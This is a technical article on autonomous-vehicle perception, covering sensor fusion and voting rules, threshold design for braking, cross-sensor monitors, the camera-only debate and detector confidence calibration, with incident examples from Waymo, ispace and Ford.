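
A car can also detect an object with high confidence and still drive into it. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi was pulling over in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, when it hit a wooden utility pole at about 8 mph. The pole stood at road level, with no kerb around it. In June, Waymo recalled all 672 of its driverless cars to change their software.

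According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the software gave the pole a low damage score, an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. The map also showed no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. Either a higher score or a mapped edge would normally have kept the car away.

A damage score is useful because it lets a car drive through steam or over a paper bag without braking. The score sets C_miss in the threshold rule. If the software rates a collision as one hundredth as harmful as needless braking, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1.01, or about 99 per cent. If it rates the harm at zero, no probability is high enough to make the car brake. More sensors and longer confirmation would have raised the estimated probability that the pole existed, but they would not have changed its damage score. Waymo's update raised the score for poles and similar permanent objects and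 added the missing edges to its maps.

### The ispace lunar landing, 2023

A filter can reject a correct reading if it compares the reading with a wrong prediction. The Japanese company ispace lost a lunar lander this way on 26 April 2023, Japan time. The lander estimated its height by adding up its measured motion and corrected the estimate with altimeter readings. To guard against altimeter failure, a filter rejected any reading that was too far from the estimate.

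In an analysis published a month later, ispace reported that the lander flew over the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres. The measured height rose suddenly, as it should have, but the software classified the altimeter as faulty and rejected its readings from then on. When its estimated altitude reached zero, the lander was still about 5 kilometres above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of propellant, and then fell.

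ispace had moved the landing site after completing the critical design review, the last major check of the design, in 2021. Its simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. The filter worked as its designers intended, for a flatter approach.

The size of the jump made the first reading suspicious, but the later readings supported it. If a gate wrongly rejects 1 per cent of correct readings and the errors are independent, the chance of five rejections in a row is one in ten billion when both the sensor and the prediction are correct. Five rejections therefore almost certainly mean that one of them has failed. A stuck altimeter would have kept giving the same height. An altimeter whose readings jump once and then fall at the lander's rate of descent is more likely to be measuring different ground. A filter can keep rejected readings, test whether they agree with one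 another, and replace its estimate if they do. Trackers do something similar when they start a new track from detections outside every gate.

### Ways to discard fewer true detections

One remedy is to replace the single decision to brake or not with several levels of response. Gentle braking does less harm than hard braking if the detection is false, so weaker evidence can justify it. Suppose it does a twentieth as much harm when the detection is false and prevents a fifth of the harm of a miss when it is true. In the earlier example, where a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false hard braking, the threshold for gentle braking is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.2 × 99), or 0.25 per cent. A radar flag with a 0.98 per cent probability of being true is too weak for hard braking but strong enough for gentle braking.

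Braking gently while the system confirms a detection can greatly shorten the stopping distance at high speed. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared during one second of confirmation, and then at 7, stops in 85 metres. A car that waits for that second without braking, as Uber's action suppression required, needs 94 metres. If the detection is false, the gentle braking slows the car by 2 metres per second and shortens the gap to the vehicle behind by about 3 metres.

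Braking that begins too late to prevent a collision can still save lives. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it began emergency braking 146 feet (45 metres) away. Citing a study of US crash data, the agency put the risk of serious or fatal injury at about 76 per cent for an impact at 74 mph and under 1 per cent at 39 mph.

Ford already uses separate thresholds for comfort and emergencies, but the crashes point to a gap between them. The cruise control leaves stationary vehicles to the emergency system, which requires high confidence because hard braking is risky. As a result, neither system responds to a stopped car detected with moderate confidence. One solution is to lower the emergency threshold as the distance shrinks. At 150 metres an attentive driver can still brake, so a threshold near 50 per cent is reasonable. Once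 the driver no longer has time to react, only the system can prevent a crash, so the threshold should drop towards 1 per cent.

Another solution is to limit hands-free mode to 62 mph if the cruise control cannot respond to stopped vehicles above that speed. The NTSB did not propose that figure, but it recommended federal guidelines that would set maximum speeds for such systems based on their capabilities. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. ArcaMax reports that Ford has required this since version 1.4.

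Tuning any of these settings requires knowing how many true detections the filter discards, but carmakers do not have to record discarded detections. The Philadelphia car's module kept only two seconds of data from before the crash. NTSB recommended that NHTSA require cars with such systems to record, among other things, "engagement and activation denial", meaning the moments when a function withheld an action. Carmakers could also use such records from ordinary driving to estimate how many true detections are discarded. If the driver brakes hard two seconds after the system discards a detection, the detection was probably real. Counting these cases gives a lower bound on the number of discarded obstacles, but it misses the dangerous cases, in which the driver does not react either.

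Regulators can test for both missed detections and false alarms. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024 and most new cars must meet from September 2029, requires emergency braking to avoid a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph and to activate at speeds up to 90 mph, in darkness as well as daylight. A car that braked for every echo could pass those tests, so the standard also has two tests for false activation. The car drives over a steel road-works plate in one and between two parked cars in the other. The system must not add braking of 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) or more in either test.

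The tests for false activation take place at 50 mph, well below the speeds at which Ford's engineers worried about bridges and signs. A manufacturer could pass both sets of tests with a system that brakes needlessly at 75 mph, and would learn of the problem from its customers, as Tesla did. The standard applies only to emergency braking, so manufacturers can still sell cruise control that ignores stopped vehicles.

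## Resolving disagreement between camera, lidar and radar

In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's software did not brake hard in response to a late detection, probably from the radar, because the camera had not confirmed it. Any car with more than one kind of sensor will have such conflicts, because darkness, fog and metal clutter affect each kind differently. The software has to determine whether a conflict is real and, if so, which reading to act on.

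### What each modality measures and what defeats it

| Modality | Measures directly | Software must infer | Natural causes of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and colour in each direction | Distance and speed | Darkness, glare, fog, dirt on the lens, an object that matches its background |
| Lidar | Distance in each direction, and so shape | Class of object | Fog, spray, snow, dust, surfaces that absorb the laser light, distortion near highly reflective signs |
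| Radar | Distance and closing speed | Shape and class | Coarse direction, echoes from guard rails and drain covers, indirect reflections, other radars |

Only the camera can read a road sign or tell the colour of a traffic light, as Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) points out.

Fog weakens cameras and lidars by the same physical process but with different results. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, uses these two formulas:

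- light reaching the camera = light from the object × e^(−βd) + light from the fog × (1 − e^(−βd))
- lidar echo = echo in clear air × e^(−2αR)

Here d and R are the distance to the object, and β and α measure how quickly the fog weakens the light. If people can see about 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre, and a car 50 metres away keeps 22 per cent of its contrast in the camera image. The laser pulse has to cross the fog twice, so if α equals β, its echo has 5 per cent of its strength in clear air. Where the fog's own reflection is stronger than that, the lidar records a nearer point instead, so it can miss the car and report a false object in front of it.

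Radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, and pass through fog with little loss. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) cites studies that found fog and rain have negligible effects on radar but moderate to severe effects on lidar and cameras. Its dataset and *FogDrive* both leave the simulated radar unchanged in bad weather, because nobody has a validated model of how weather degrades it. A network trained on such data gets no examples of radar degraded by wet weather, although water on a radar's cover does weaken its signal.

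Measurements in artificial rain also need care, because the rain can be lighter than the test setting. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) reports that one outdoor test site set to 10, 25 and 50 millimetres of rain an hour produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. A sensor that passes the heaviest of these tests has been tested in only about 62 per cent of the stated rainfall.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, ran an unmodified detector on a large collection of real driving photographs. With a confidence threshold set to miss no more than 20 per cent of objects on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36 per cent at night. Lowering the threshold until the night figure returned to 20 per cent produced between 43 and 117 false detections per image. On a separate set of bad-weather images, one threshold for all conditions missed 25 per cent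 of objects in fog. The main practical reason for adding another modality is that lowering the threshold alone recovers what a camera misses in the dark only by adding many false detections.

### Aligning measurements in time and position

Before software can compare two sensors, it has to convert their measurements to the same moment and coordinate system. A camera takes a picture in a few thousandths of a second, but a rotating lidar may take 0.1 seconds to sweep the scene. The software uses each measurement's timestamp and the car's motion to work out where every point would have been at a common moment.

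Correcting for the car's own motion does not account for the movement of other objects. If a camera frame is 0.05 seconds older than the lidar points, another car crossing at 15 metres per second appears in two places 0.75 metres apart. A wrong timestamp is worse, because it also spoils the correction for the car's own motion. At 30 metres per second, a timestamp error of 0.05 seconds shifts the apparent position of every stationary object by 1.5 metres.

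A small error in a sensor's mounting angle can also look like disagreement. Suppose vibration has turned the camera by 1 degree relative to the lidar. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, everything in the image moves by about 17 pixels. A pedestrian 0.6 metres wide fills 60 pixels at a distance of 10 metres, so the lidar points still fall mostly inside the camera's box. At 50 metres she fills only 12 pixels, and all the lidar points land beside the box. The software then has one object detected only by the camera and another detected only by the lidar, although both sensors have detected the same pedestrian correctly.

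The pattern of disagreement across many objects helps identify its cause. An error in the mounting angle shifts all objects in the same direction, and the shift in metres grows with distance. A timing error causes a shift that grows with speed and disappears when everything is standing still. An error by one detector usually affects only one object. A monitor that looks at a single mismatch cannot tell these causes apart, so it should also check the objects on which the sensors agree.

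### Matching objects across sensors

Once the measurements are aligned, the software matches camera objects to lidar objects. It can use the gate described earlier, with the uncertainties of both sensors included in S. These uncertainties differ by direction. A camera locates an object precisely from side to side but only roughly in distance, whereas a radar does the opposite.

Suppose a camera places a pedestrian 44 metres ahead with a standard deviation of 4 metres, and a lidar places her at 40 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The 4-metre difference gives d² = 16 ÷ (16 + 0.01), or about 1, so the readings agree. If the readings differed by 1 metre sideways, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, d² would be 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50, and the software should treat them as two objects.

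The system can then combine matched readings by weighting each one by 1 ÷ variance. This gives a pedestrian distance of 40.0 metres, because the lidar's weight is 1,600 times the camera's. The system doesn't have to choose between sensors as long as their stated uncertainties are right.

An object that only one sensor detects is harder to resolve, because there is no second value to average. The software must first work out whether the other sensor could have detected the object, since a missing detection is evidence against it only in that case. The object may be outside that sensor's range or field of view, or hidden from a camera behind the windscreen but not from a lidar on the roof.

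### Voting rules

A channel here means one sensor and its own detector. This example assumes that each channel has a one in a thousand chance of missing a real object and the same chance of reporting a false one at a given spot, and that the channels err independently. Multiplying these probabilities gives the results below. The last column assumes ten checks a second at that spot, with errors also independent from one check to the next.

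| Rule for accepting an object | Real object missed | False detection | False detections over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 36 an hour |
| Any of two | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 72 an hour |
| Both of two | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 28 hours |
| Two of three | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9 hours |

Two-of-three voting fails when any two channels err together, and there are three such pairs, so its failure rate is 3 × 0.001². It keeps the rates of both errors low but requires a third channel. All these figures assume that the channels err independently. A cause that affects several channels at once, such as an object unfamiliar to every detector, would make them far too optimistic.

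They also depend on the channels being equally good. Suppose darkness raises the camera channel's miss rate to 30 per cent, roughly the night figure that Taylor and colleagues measured. A two-of-three rule then misses 6 objects in 10,000, which is 200 times as many as before. Switching the camera off and requiring the other two channels to agree raises this to 20 in 10,000, because even a weak camera channel sometimes confirms an object that another channel has missed. If the software instead accepts an object from either of the two remaining channels, misses fall to one in a million and false detections rise to two in a thousand. The rule therefore has to change when a sensor drops out.

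### Asymmetric rules

Because missing an obstacle can do far more harm than braking needlessly, many designs let a single sensor's detection count as an obstacle but treat a space as free only if the sensors agree that it is. With two channels, this is the any-of-two rule, with its two false detections in a thousand. With the graded braking described earlier, a detection from a single channel would at first trigger only gentle braking.

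Agreement on free space should rest on positive evidence. If a laser pulse returns from a wall, the path to the wall was empty. If no pulse returns, the space may be empty, or a dark surface or fog may have absorbed the light. An occupancy grid, which stores the probability that each cell of the ground is occupied, can distinguish free space from unknown space, whereas an object list has no entry for either.

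An asymmetric rule lets any single sensor stop the car. A lidar that records false points in dense fog would stop it repeatedly, so the rule is tolerable only if the software can detect when the lidar data is poor and give it less weight.

### Monitors that compare channels

In 2021, Buerkle and colleagues built an early monitor of this kind, a lidar grid covering 100 by 100 metres. It counts a reported object as a false detection if no cell within the object's area reaches an occupancy probability of 0.8. It counts a cell above 0.8 as a miss if the cell lies outside every reported object.

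The monitor's sensitivity was tested by moving objects in a driving simulator's true object list further away by a fixed amount and counting how many of these errors it found. With 0.5-metre cells, it found over 90 per cent of errors once they reached 0.7 metres. With 0.2-metre cells, it reached the same rate at 0.4 metres. The cell size limits what the monitor can find because a small shift can leave a point in the same cell. On real lidar recordings, it found only about 90 per cent of large errors, because other objects partly or completely hid the rest. It raised no false alarms until the random error in the reported positions exceeded about 0.3 metres. Each check took 18 milliseconds on a small processor of a type that can meet vehicle safety standards.

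The design has several blind spots:

- It is poor at detecting objects reported too close to the car, because the reported area may still overlap the real object. Buerkle and colleagues accept this because such an error makes the car more cautious.
- The grid holds positions only, so a separate check on motion has to find speed errors. A constant error had to reach 6 metres per second before that check found it reliably, twice the size they consider critical.
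- The program removes points that belong to the ground or to structures the car can drive under. If it wrongly removes the points of a flat object or a high trailer, the monitor cannot find that object.

The errors in these tests were artificial shifts of a perfect list. The tests show how large an error must be for the monitor to detect it, but not how many of a real detector's errors it would catch.

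*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares the object lists of several trained models with one another instead of checking one model against raw lidar points. The monitor calculates a safe zone around the car from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size, and requires a majority of the models to confirm every object inside the zone. It compares class, distance and box size, with tolerances taken from a hazard analysis. Limiting the comparison to the safe zone avoids alarms about distant objects that are within range of only one sensor. When a model's output deviates too far, the software excludes it from the combined list and records the data for retraining.

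The team tried this on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot, with one camera model and one lidar model. They fixed a poster of a car to a box and put the box on the road. The camera model classified it as a truck, and the lidar model found a few points but assigned no class. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor detected the mismatch and the car made an emergency stop.

With only two models, a majority requires both to agree, so the monitor could detect a disagreement but not determine which model was right. Stopping was sensible because there was a real box on the road, but the test did not include a case in which the car should have kept going. A third model would allow a true majority vote, but the vote could exclude the correct model. If only the lidar model detects a pedestrian in the dark, for example, the other two could outvote it, which would be dangerous unless the disagreement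 also slows the car.

Aslam and colleagues also planned a channel that uses no trained model. It groups lidar points into clusters, fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians, and would take over in scenes unlike the training data. Their tests did not include the switch to this channel or measure rates of missed errors or false alarms.

### Merging data in one network or merging object lists

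The monitors above need separate outputs to compare. Late fusion provides them because each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges the finished object lists. Early fusion combines the sensors' data inside one network, which produces a single list. In many current networks, a separate encoder first converts each sensor's data into a grid of numbers that describes the scene from above, and later layers merge the grids. Some researchers call this intermediate or feature-level fusion.

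Early fusion can use evidence too weak for either detector alone. Suppose one candidate spot in a hundred contains a pedestrian, and at one spot the camera data alone raise the probability to 40 per cent, as do the lidar data alone. If each detector deletes everything below 50 per cent, neither reports a pedestrian there and late fusion has nothing to merge. Early fusion combines the evidence first, which gives a probability of 98 per cent if the two pieces of evidence are independent. Late fusion could also find the pedestrian, but only if the detectors passed on their weak candidates with reliable probabilities.

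In early fusion, bad data from one sensor can corrupt the combined result, and there is no second list to check it against. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) describes a substantial loss of accuracy in such networks when camera or lidar data are missing, corrupted or noisy. Developers have responded by training networks to cope with a bad sensor. According to Possenti and colleagues, these methods hide the degradation without identifying the faulty sensor, so the car needs a separate diagnosis to detect that it has lost part of its protection.

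A car can use both approaches by driving on the merged list and keeping a simpler lidar or radar channel outside the network for checking. Buerkle and colleagues' grid works this way, although errors from a lidar that feeds both the network and the monitor can affect both.

### Experiments that remove or corrupt one sensor

*MambaFusion* (2026) trained a camera and lidar network with a 15 per cent probability of blanking out a sensor at random, then tested it after the complete loss of one modality. It used precision, a standard detection score that rewards finding real objects and penalises false ones, and an overall score that also counts errors in position, size and speed.

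| Sensor removed | Precision kept | Overall score kept |
|---|---|---|
| All cameras | 85.2% | 87.9% |
| Lidar | 67.3% | 79.7% |

The network lost a third of its precision without lidar but only about a seventh without cameras, because its score on this benchmark depends on accurate distances, which lidar supplies. The benchmark does not cover traffic lights or signs, so the table understates how much a car would lose without its cameras.

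*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) found the same asymmetry with partly blocked sensors. Clean lidar data made up for a blocked camera, but blocking the lidar shortened the range at which the network could detect objects, even when the camera was unobstructed.

Corrupted data can do more harm than missing data because a network may keep relying on it. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports tests of networks that assign every point in a scene to an object or a surface. Sensor failures and misalignment between camera and lidar lowered the scores of leading fusion networks by 5 to 16 points out of 100, and a fusion network with a corrupted camera could score lower than a network using a single working sensor. The paper proposes a network that uses divergence between its internal representations to estimate how uncertain the camera's contribution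 is, and gives the camera less weight when uncertainty is higher. With failing sensors, this network lost 1.2 points, compared with about 5 for a strong existing one. When the researchers rotated one sensor relative to the other, it scored 4.5 to 12.6 points higher than existing networks.

Giving a whole sensor one weight is often too crude. In K-Radar, a set of recordings in varied weather, *RAF* (2026) found 21 sequences with a clear camera image, 9 in which snow, rain or fog hid the whole image, and 28 in which they hid only part of it. *SARFusion* (2026) therefore chooses separately for each object whether to use the camera, the lidar or both, based on an estimate for the whole scene and evidence about that object. Another trained component makes this choice, and it can be wrong in weather that was not in its training data.

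### The case for cameras alone, and the reply

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that extra sensors create "sensor contention". In an August 2025 post quoted in Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025), he asked: "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He wrote that this ambiguity increases risk and that Tesla had turned off its radars to improve safety. He added that snow, rain and dust scatter lidar pulses.

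Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI software, argued in January 2026 that self-driving "is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem", according to New India Abroad's *Online fury at Tesla VP Elluswamy’s 'need AI, not sensors' claim* (2026). In his view, the cameras already record enough information, and the hard part is extracting it.

Waymo's robotaxis carry all three sensors. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) that cameras are a reasonable choice for a system that assists a driver or roughly matches one, since people drive with eyes alone. But for a car that must be far safer than a person, he says, weak sensing produces a safety curve that "flattens out way too early". Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) describes the recordings he showed in support. In a dust storm in Phoenix, the camera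 image showed almost nothing while the lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside. In another case, a branch caught on a car and blocked a sensor, and the car used its other sensors to drive back to its depot.

Dolgov answers the question of which sensor wins by saying that the sensors are "not backups to each other". Each has its own encoder, and one network merges them into a single view. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that visibility was far better with all three sensor types than with any removed.

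When sensors disagree about a measured quantity such as distance, weighting each reading by its uncertainty gives a better estimate than either sensor alone. The conflict is harder to resolve when one sensor reports an object and another does not. Ford's software handled that case by ignoring the radar, and *Perception Beyond the Visible* shows that poor merging can make two sensors worse than one. But removing a sensor also removes the evidence of a conflict. If the camera misses a pedestrian, a car with no other sensor has nothing to reveal the error.

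Musk has partly conceded this point. In a 2021 private message published by Electrek, he wrote that vision with high-resolution radar "would be better than pure vision", but that no such radar existed. Waymo (2026) says it now uses imaging radars that measure the size of objects as well as their distance and speed. In his 2025 post, Musk said Waymo's cars could not drive on highways because of sensor contention, but by February 2026 Waymo was running driverless cars on a growing network of freeways.

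Darkness still limits Tesla's robotaxi service. In October 2026 the company extended its hours in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m. Musk said the main remaining problem is avoiding pets that are hard to see, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac" (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). Lidar does not depend on that contrast. With beams 0.1 degrees apart, it would place about four rows of points on an animal 15 centimetres tall at 20 metres, by day or night. A car travelling at 15 metres per second can just stop in that distance. NHTSA has also investigated crashes of Tesla's driver-assistance system in poor visibility.

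Tesla's experience with needless braking gives some support to both sides. Some of the incidents coincided with the switch to cameras alone, but they fell to a handful after software updates, without Tesla bringing back radar. It is unknown how much, if at all, the updates also reduced true detections.

Crash statistics cannot settle the dispute yet. Electrek reports that Waymo's cars had 94 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 220 million miles, and that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about three times as often as human drivers even with a safety monitor in the car. But the two fleets differ in maps, software, routes and amount of driving as well as sensors, and Tesla's had covered only 380,000 miles with nobody supervising in the car. Thirumalai told Fortune (2025) that the lack of comparable safety measures rules out a statistical comparison between Waymo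 and other systems, and would not say directly whether camera-only cars are safe. Testing Dolgov's claim about the safety curve would require changing only the sensors and keeping the same software team, training data and roads. Waymo's comparison of models with and without each sensor comes closest, but the company has described the result without giving figures.

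## Confidence scores that stay high when the detector is wrong

Weighting each sensor by its uncertainty, as described in the previous section, works only if the stated uncertainties are right. A detector's nearest equivalent is the confidence score in its object list, but a score of 0.95 often does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the object is there.

### Where the score comes from

For each candidate box and each class, the last layer of the network computes a raw number z, the logit, which can take any value. A fixed formula then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

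score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function converts a logit of 0 to a score of 0.5 and a logit of 2.94 to a score of 0.95. Networks that pick one class from a list use a related formula, softmax, which makes the scores of all the classes add up to 1.

Training penalises the network by −log(score of the correct class), so even after it gets nearly all its training examples right, it can keep reducing the penalty by making its scores more extreme. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed the effect of this in an image classifier in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Late in training, the network's error rate on new images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the penalty on those images rose, because it was right more often but far too confident when it was wrong. This overconfidence was worse in larger networks.

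Overconfidence is not inevitable. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) found that the most recent image classifiers were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration suffered less in unfamiliar conditions. In detectors, the step that discards excess candidate boxes also changes which scores remain. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that in Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, the raw scores for objects were too low and the scores after this step were too high.

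An altimeter's maker compares many readings with known heights and publishes the spread of the differences as its error bar. A detector, however, calculates a confidence score from a single scene, without comparing the result with reality. The score also usually covers the object's existence and class but not its position, so a car with a score of 0.96 may still be a metre out of place.

### Calibration and its measures

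A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Among detections with a score of 0.8, 80 per cent should be correct, and the same should hold for every other score:

P(correct | score = p) = p

No finite test can check every value of p, so researchers sort the outputs into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its share of correct outputs. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

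ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ n) × |share correct in bin b − average score in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and n is the total. Suppose one bin holds 600 detections with an average score of 0.95 that are right 88 per cent of the time, and another holds 400 with an average of 0.60 that are right 55 per cent of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.062, or 6.2 percentage points. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 7 percentage points.

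The detection version, D-ECE, uses the same formula but measures the "share correct" as precision, the share of reported objects that are real. This requires a rule for when a box counts as real. On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, the centre of the box must lie within 2 metres of the real object's centre. A box 1.9 metres off therefore counts as fully correct, although an error of about 1 metre can put a car in the wrong lane.

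Location-aware calibration error (LaECE) corrects this by giving partial credit. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses a form in which a matched box gets 1 − (distance ÷ 2 metres) and a false detection gets 0. Under this measure, a perfectly calibrated detector would give a score of 0.5 to boxes that are typically 1 metre off.

One number cannot express both the chance that an object exists and the accuracy of its box. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (2024), Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues adjusted a detector's scores to match its precision. D-ECE, the gap between score and precision, fell from 12.8 to 1.3 points, but LaECE, which also accounts for box accuracy, rose from 13.2 to 15.7. They also found that published comparisons depended heavily on the score below which researchers discarded boxes before evaluation. One method designed to improve calibration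 beat a much simpler one at the usual cut-off of 0.30 but did worse at every other cut-off tested.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to repair scores is to divide every logit by one constant, the temperature T:

new score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z/T))

A temperature T above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it. With T = 2, for example, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. Engineers run the finished network on labelled examples kept out of training and choose the T that minimises the same penalty used in training. The network does not change. Guo and colleagues used this method to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer classifier with 100 object classes from 16.5 to 1.3 points.

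Two other common methods are Platt scaling, which replaces z with a × z + b to allow a shift as well as a stretch, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function that maps old scores to new ones. Kuzucu and colleagues applied both to 14 detectors, and each reduced the calibration error on all of them. On one detector, both also did better than five methods that build calibration into training, although they take very little computation to fit.

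All these methods need labelled examples that resemble the conditions of use. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted the staircase on photographs from a different collection, D-ECE was 14.2 points, worse than the unadjusted detector's 12.8.

### How a good average hides a bad score

Suppose a detector gives 10,000 detections a score of 0.95. Of these, 9,900 come from clear weather and 100 from fog:

| Conditions | Detections | Correct | Share correct | Gap from the score |
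|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,900 | 9,504 | 96% | 1 point |
| Fog | 100 | 40 | 40% | 55 points |
| All | 10,000 | 9,544 | 95.4% | 0.4 points |

A calibration test on all 10,000 would show almost no error. Temperature scaling would not help either, because the scores are already right overall and a single temperature treats clear and foggy scenes alike. But a car in fog encounters only the cases in the second row, possibly for an hour. Its planner would act on a confidence of 95 per cent when the true probability of an object is 40 per cent.

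The remedy is to measure calibration separately for each group of conditions, but the number of groups grows quickly. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020), which introduced D-ECE, also groups detections by the box's horizontal and vertical position, width and height. Five bins for each of these and for the score make 5⁵ = 3,125 bins, and dividing the data by weather would add more.

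### Measurements under distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. Beemelmanns and colleagues measured its effect on two detectors trained on nuScenes, one using cameras and the other lidar. They fitted several corrections to the confidence scores on 40 per cent of the validation recordings and tested them on the rest. They then tested the same detectors on recordings altered to imitate fog, snow, blur, bad lighting, missing lidar points and similar problems at three levels of severity. The table gives D-ECE in points, averaged over classes and over a range of score cut-offs.

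| Repair | Camera, normal | Camera, altered | Lidar, normal | Lidar, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| One staircase for all classes | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| One staircase per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

Fitting a separate staircase for each class worked much better than using a single one, because a detector may be overconfident about traffic cones and underconfident about lorries. Under the altered conditions, the error left after per-class correction more than doubled for the camera and almost quadrupled for the lidar, but the correction still removed over 40 per cent of the camera's error and about two thirds of the lidar's. Beemelmanns and colleagues describe ordinary repairs as close to useless in these conditions, but their figures support that only for the camera with a single staircase.

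The errors also varied within these averages. With one staircase per class, the camera's error was 5.9 points in simulated fog and 9.1 in overexposed images. The alterations were artificial, but a change of city had a similar effect. A camera detector trained and repaired on the Boston recordings had an error of 5.1 points in Singapore, compared with 10.1 without repair.

How much bad weather or darkness worsens calibration depends on the type of detector. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that the expected calibration error (ECE) of Faster R-CNN rose from 20 points in clear weather to 28 in rain, and that of DETR, a transformer-based detector, rose from 44 to 58 at night. YOLO detectors kept a low ECE throughout.

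Shift can also make scores too low. Taylor and colleagues trained a second model to turn a detector's outputs into probabilities, using 3.3 million detections from one collection of driving photographs. On new photographs from that collection, the probabilities were off by only 0.11 points on average. On fog photographs from a different collection, 17 per cent of the detections given a probability near 9.1 per cent were real. A filter set at 9.1 per cent would therefore discard more true objects in fog than its designers intended.

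*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) reviews about 60 methods for adapting detectors to new conditions and finds that almost none explicitly address calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Many of these methods depend on calibration because they let the detector label images from the new conditions and then train on its most confident labels. If a confident label is wrong, the next round of training makes the same error more likely and more confident. According to the review, calibration is also difficult to repair because temperature scaling needs labelled examples from the new conditions, which are not available when a car first encounters them.

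### A missed object has no score

D-ECE measures calibration only on the objects a detector reports. If a set of images contains 100 pedestrians and the detector correctly reports ten of them, each with a score of 1.0, its calibration error is zero even though it missed 90 people. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) lists ignoring missed objects among the measure's known drawbacks.

A detector's calibration error can fall even as its detections get worse. Kuzucu and colleagues tested a detector on clear street photographs and on others with artificial fog. Its location-aware calibration error was slightly lower in fog, at 18.5 points compared with 20.3 in clear conditions. But a combined measure of misses, false detections and position errors, on which 100 is the worst possible result, rose from 57 to 69. Adjusting the confidence scores with a fitted step function reduced the calibration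 error in fog to 10.0, but the combined measure stayed about the same, at 69.5.

Lowering the score threshold recovers some missed objects, but not all. Taylor and colleagues kept every box with a score of at least 0.001, and their detector still missed 11 to 18 per cent of the objects. Deshmukh and colleagues explain that later stages of the software cannot make up for this, because they have nothing to score or correct if the network never proposes a box at the right place.

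### Ensembles

Developers can train several networks from different random starting points and run them all, instead of trusting one network's score. Disagreement between the networks about an object is a sign of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation to train because it uses a single network, which it runs several times with random parts switched off.

Beemelmanns and colleagues tried both with six runs per scene. The ensemble's D-ECE was 9.1 points for the camera and 16.0 for the lidar, slightly worse than a single unrepaired network. Its camera accuracy also fell from 38 to 33 out of 100. Much of the trouble came from merging six sets of boxes into one, which tended to group neighbouring cones and barriers together. Doubling the number of runs did not help.

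The spread of the six positions was also a poor measure of position uncertainty. Beemelmanns and colleagues compared the share of true positions that should have fallen inside each interval with the share that did. For the camera, the two shares differed by 29 percentage points on average, where 50 is the worst possible. For a single network trained to estimate its own position uncertainty, the gap was 4.4 points, or 1.7 after a temperature correction for each class. On the altered images, the corrected gap rose to 3.8 points. Gates and sensor fusion both rely on such uncertainties, so errors in the uncertainties affect both.

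This experiment does not rule out ensembles for scenes with fewer objects, where merging is easier. But any ensemble can be confidently wrong if all its members learned the same mistake from the same training examples.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

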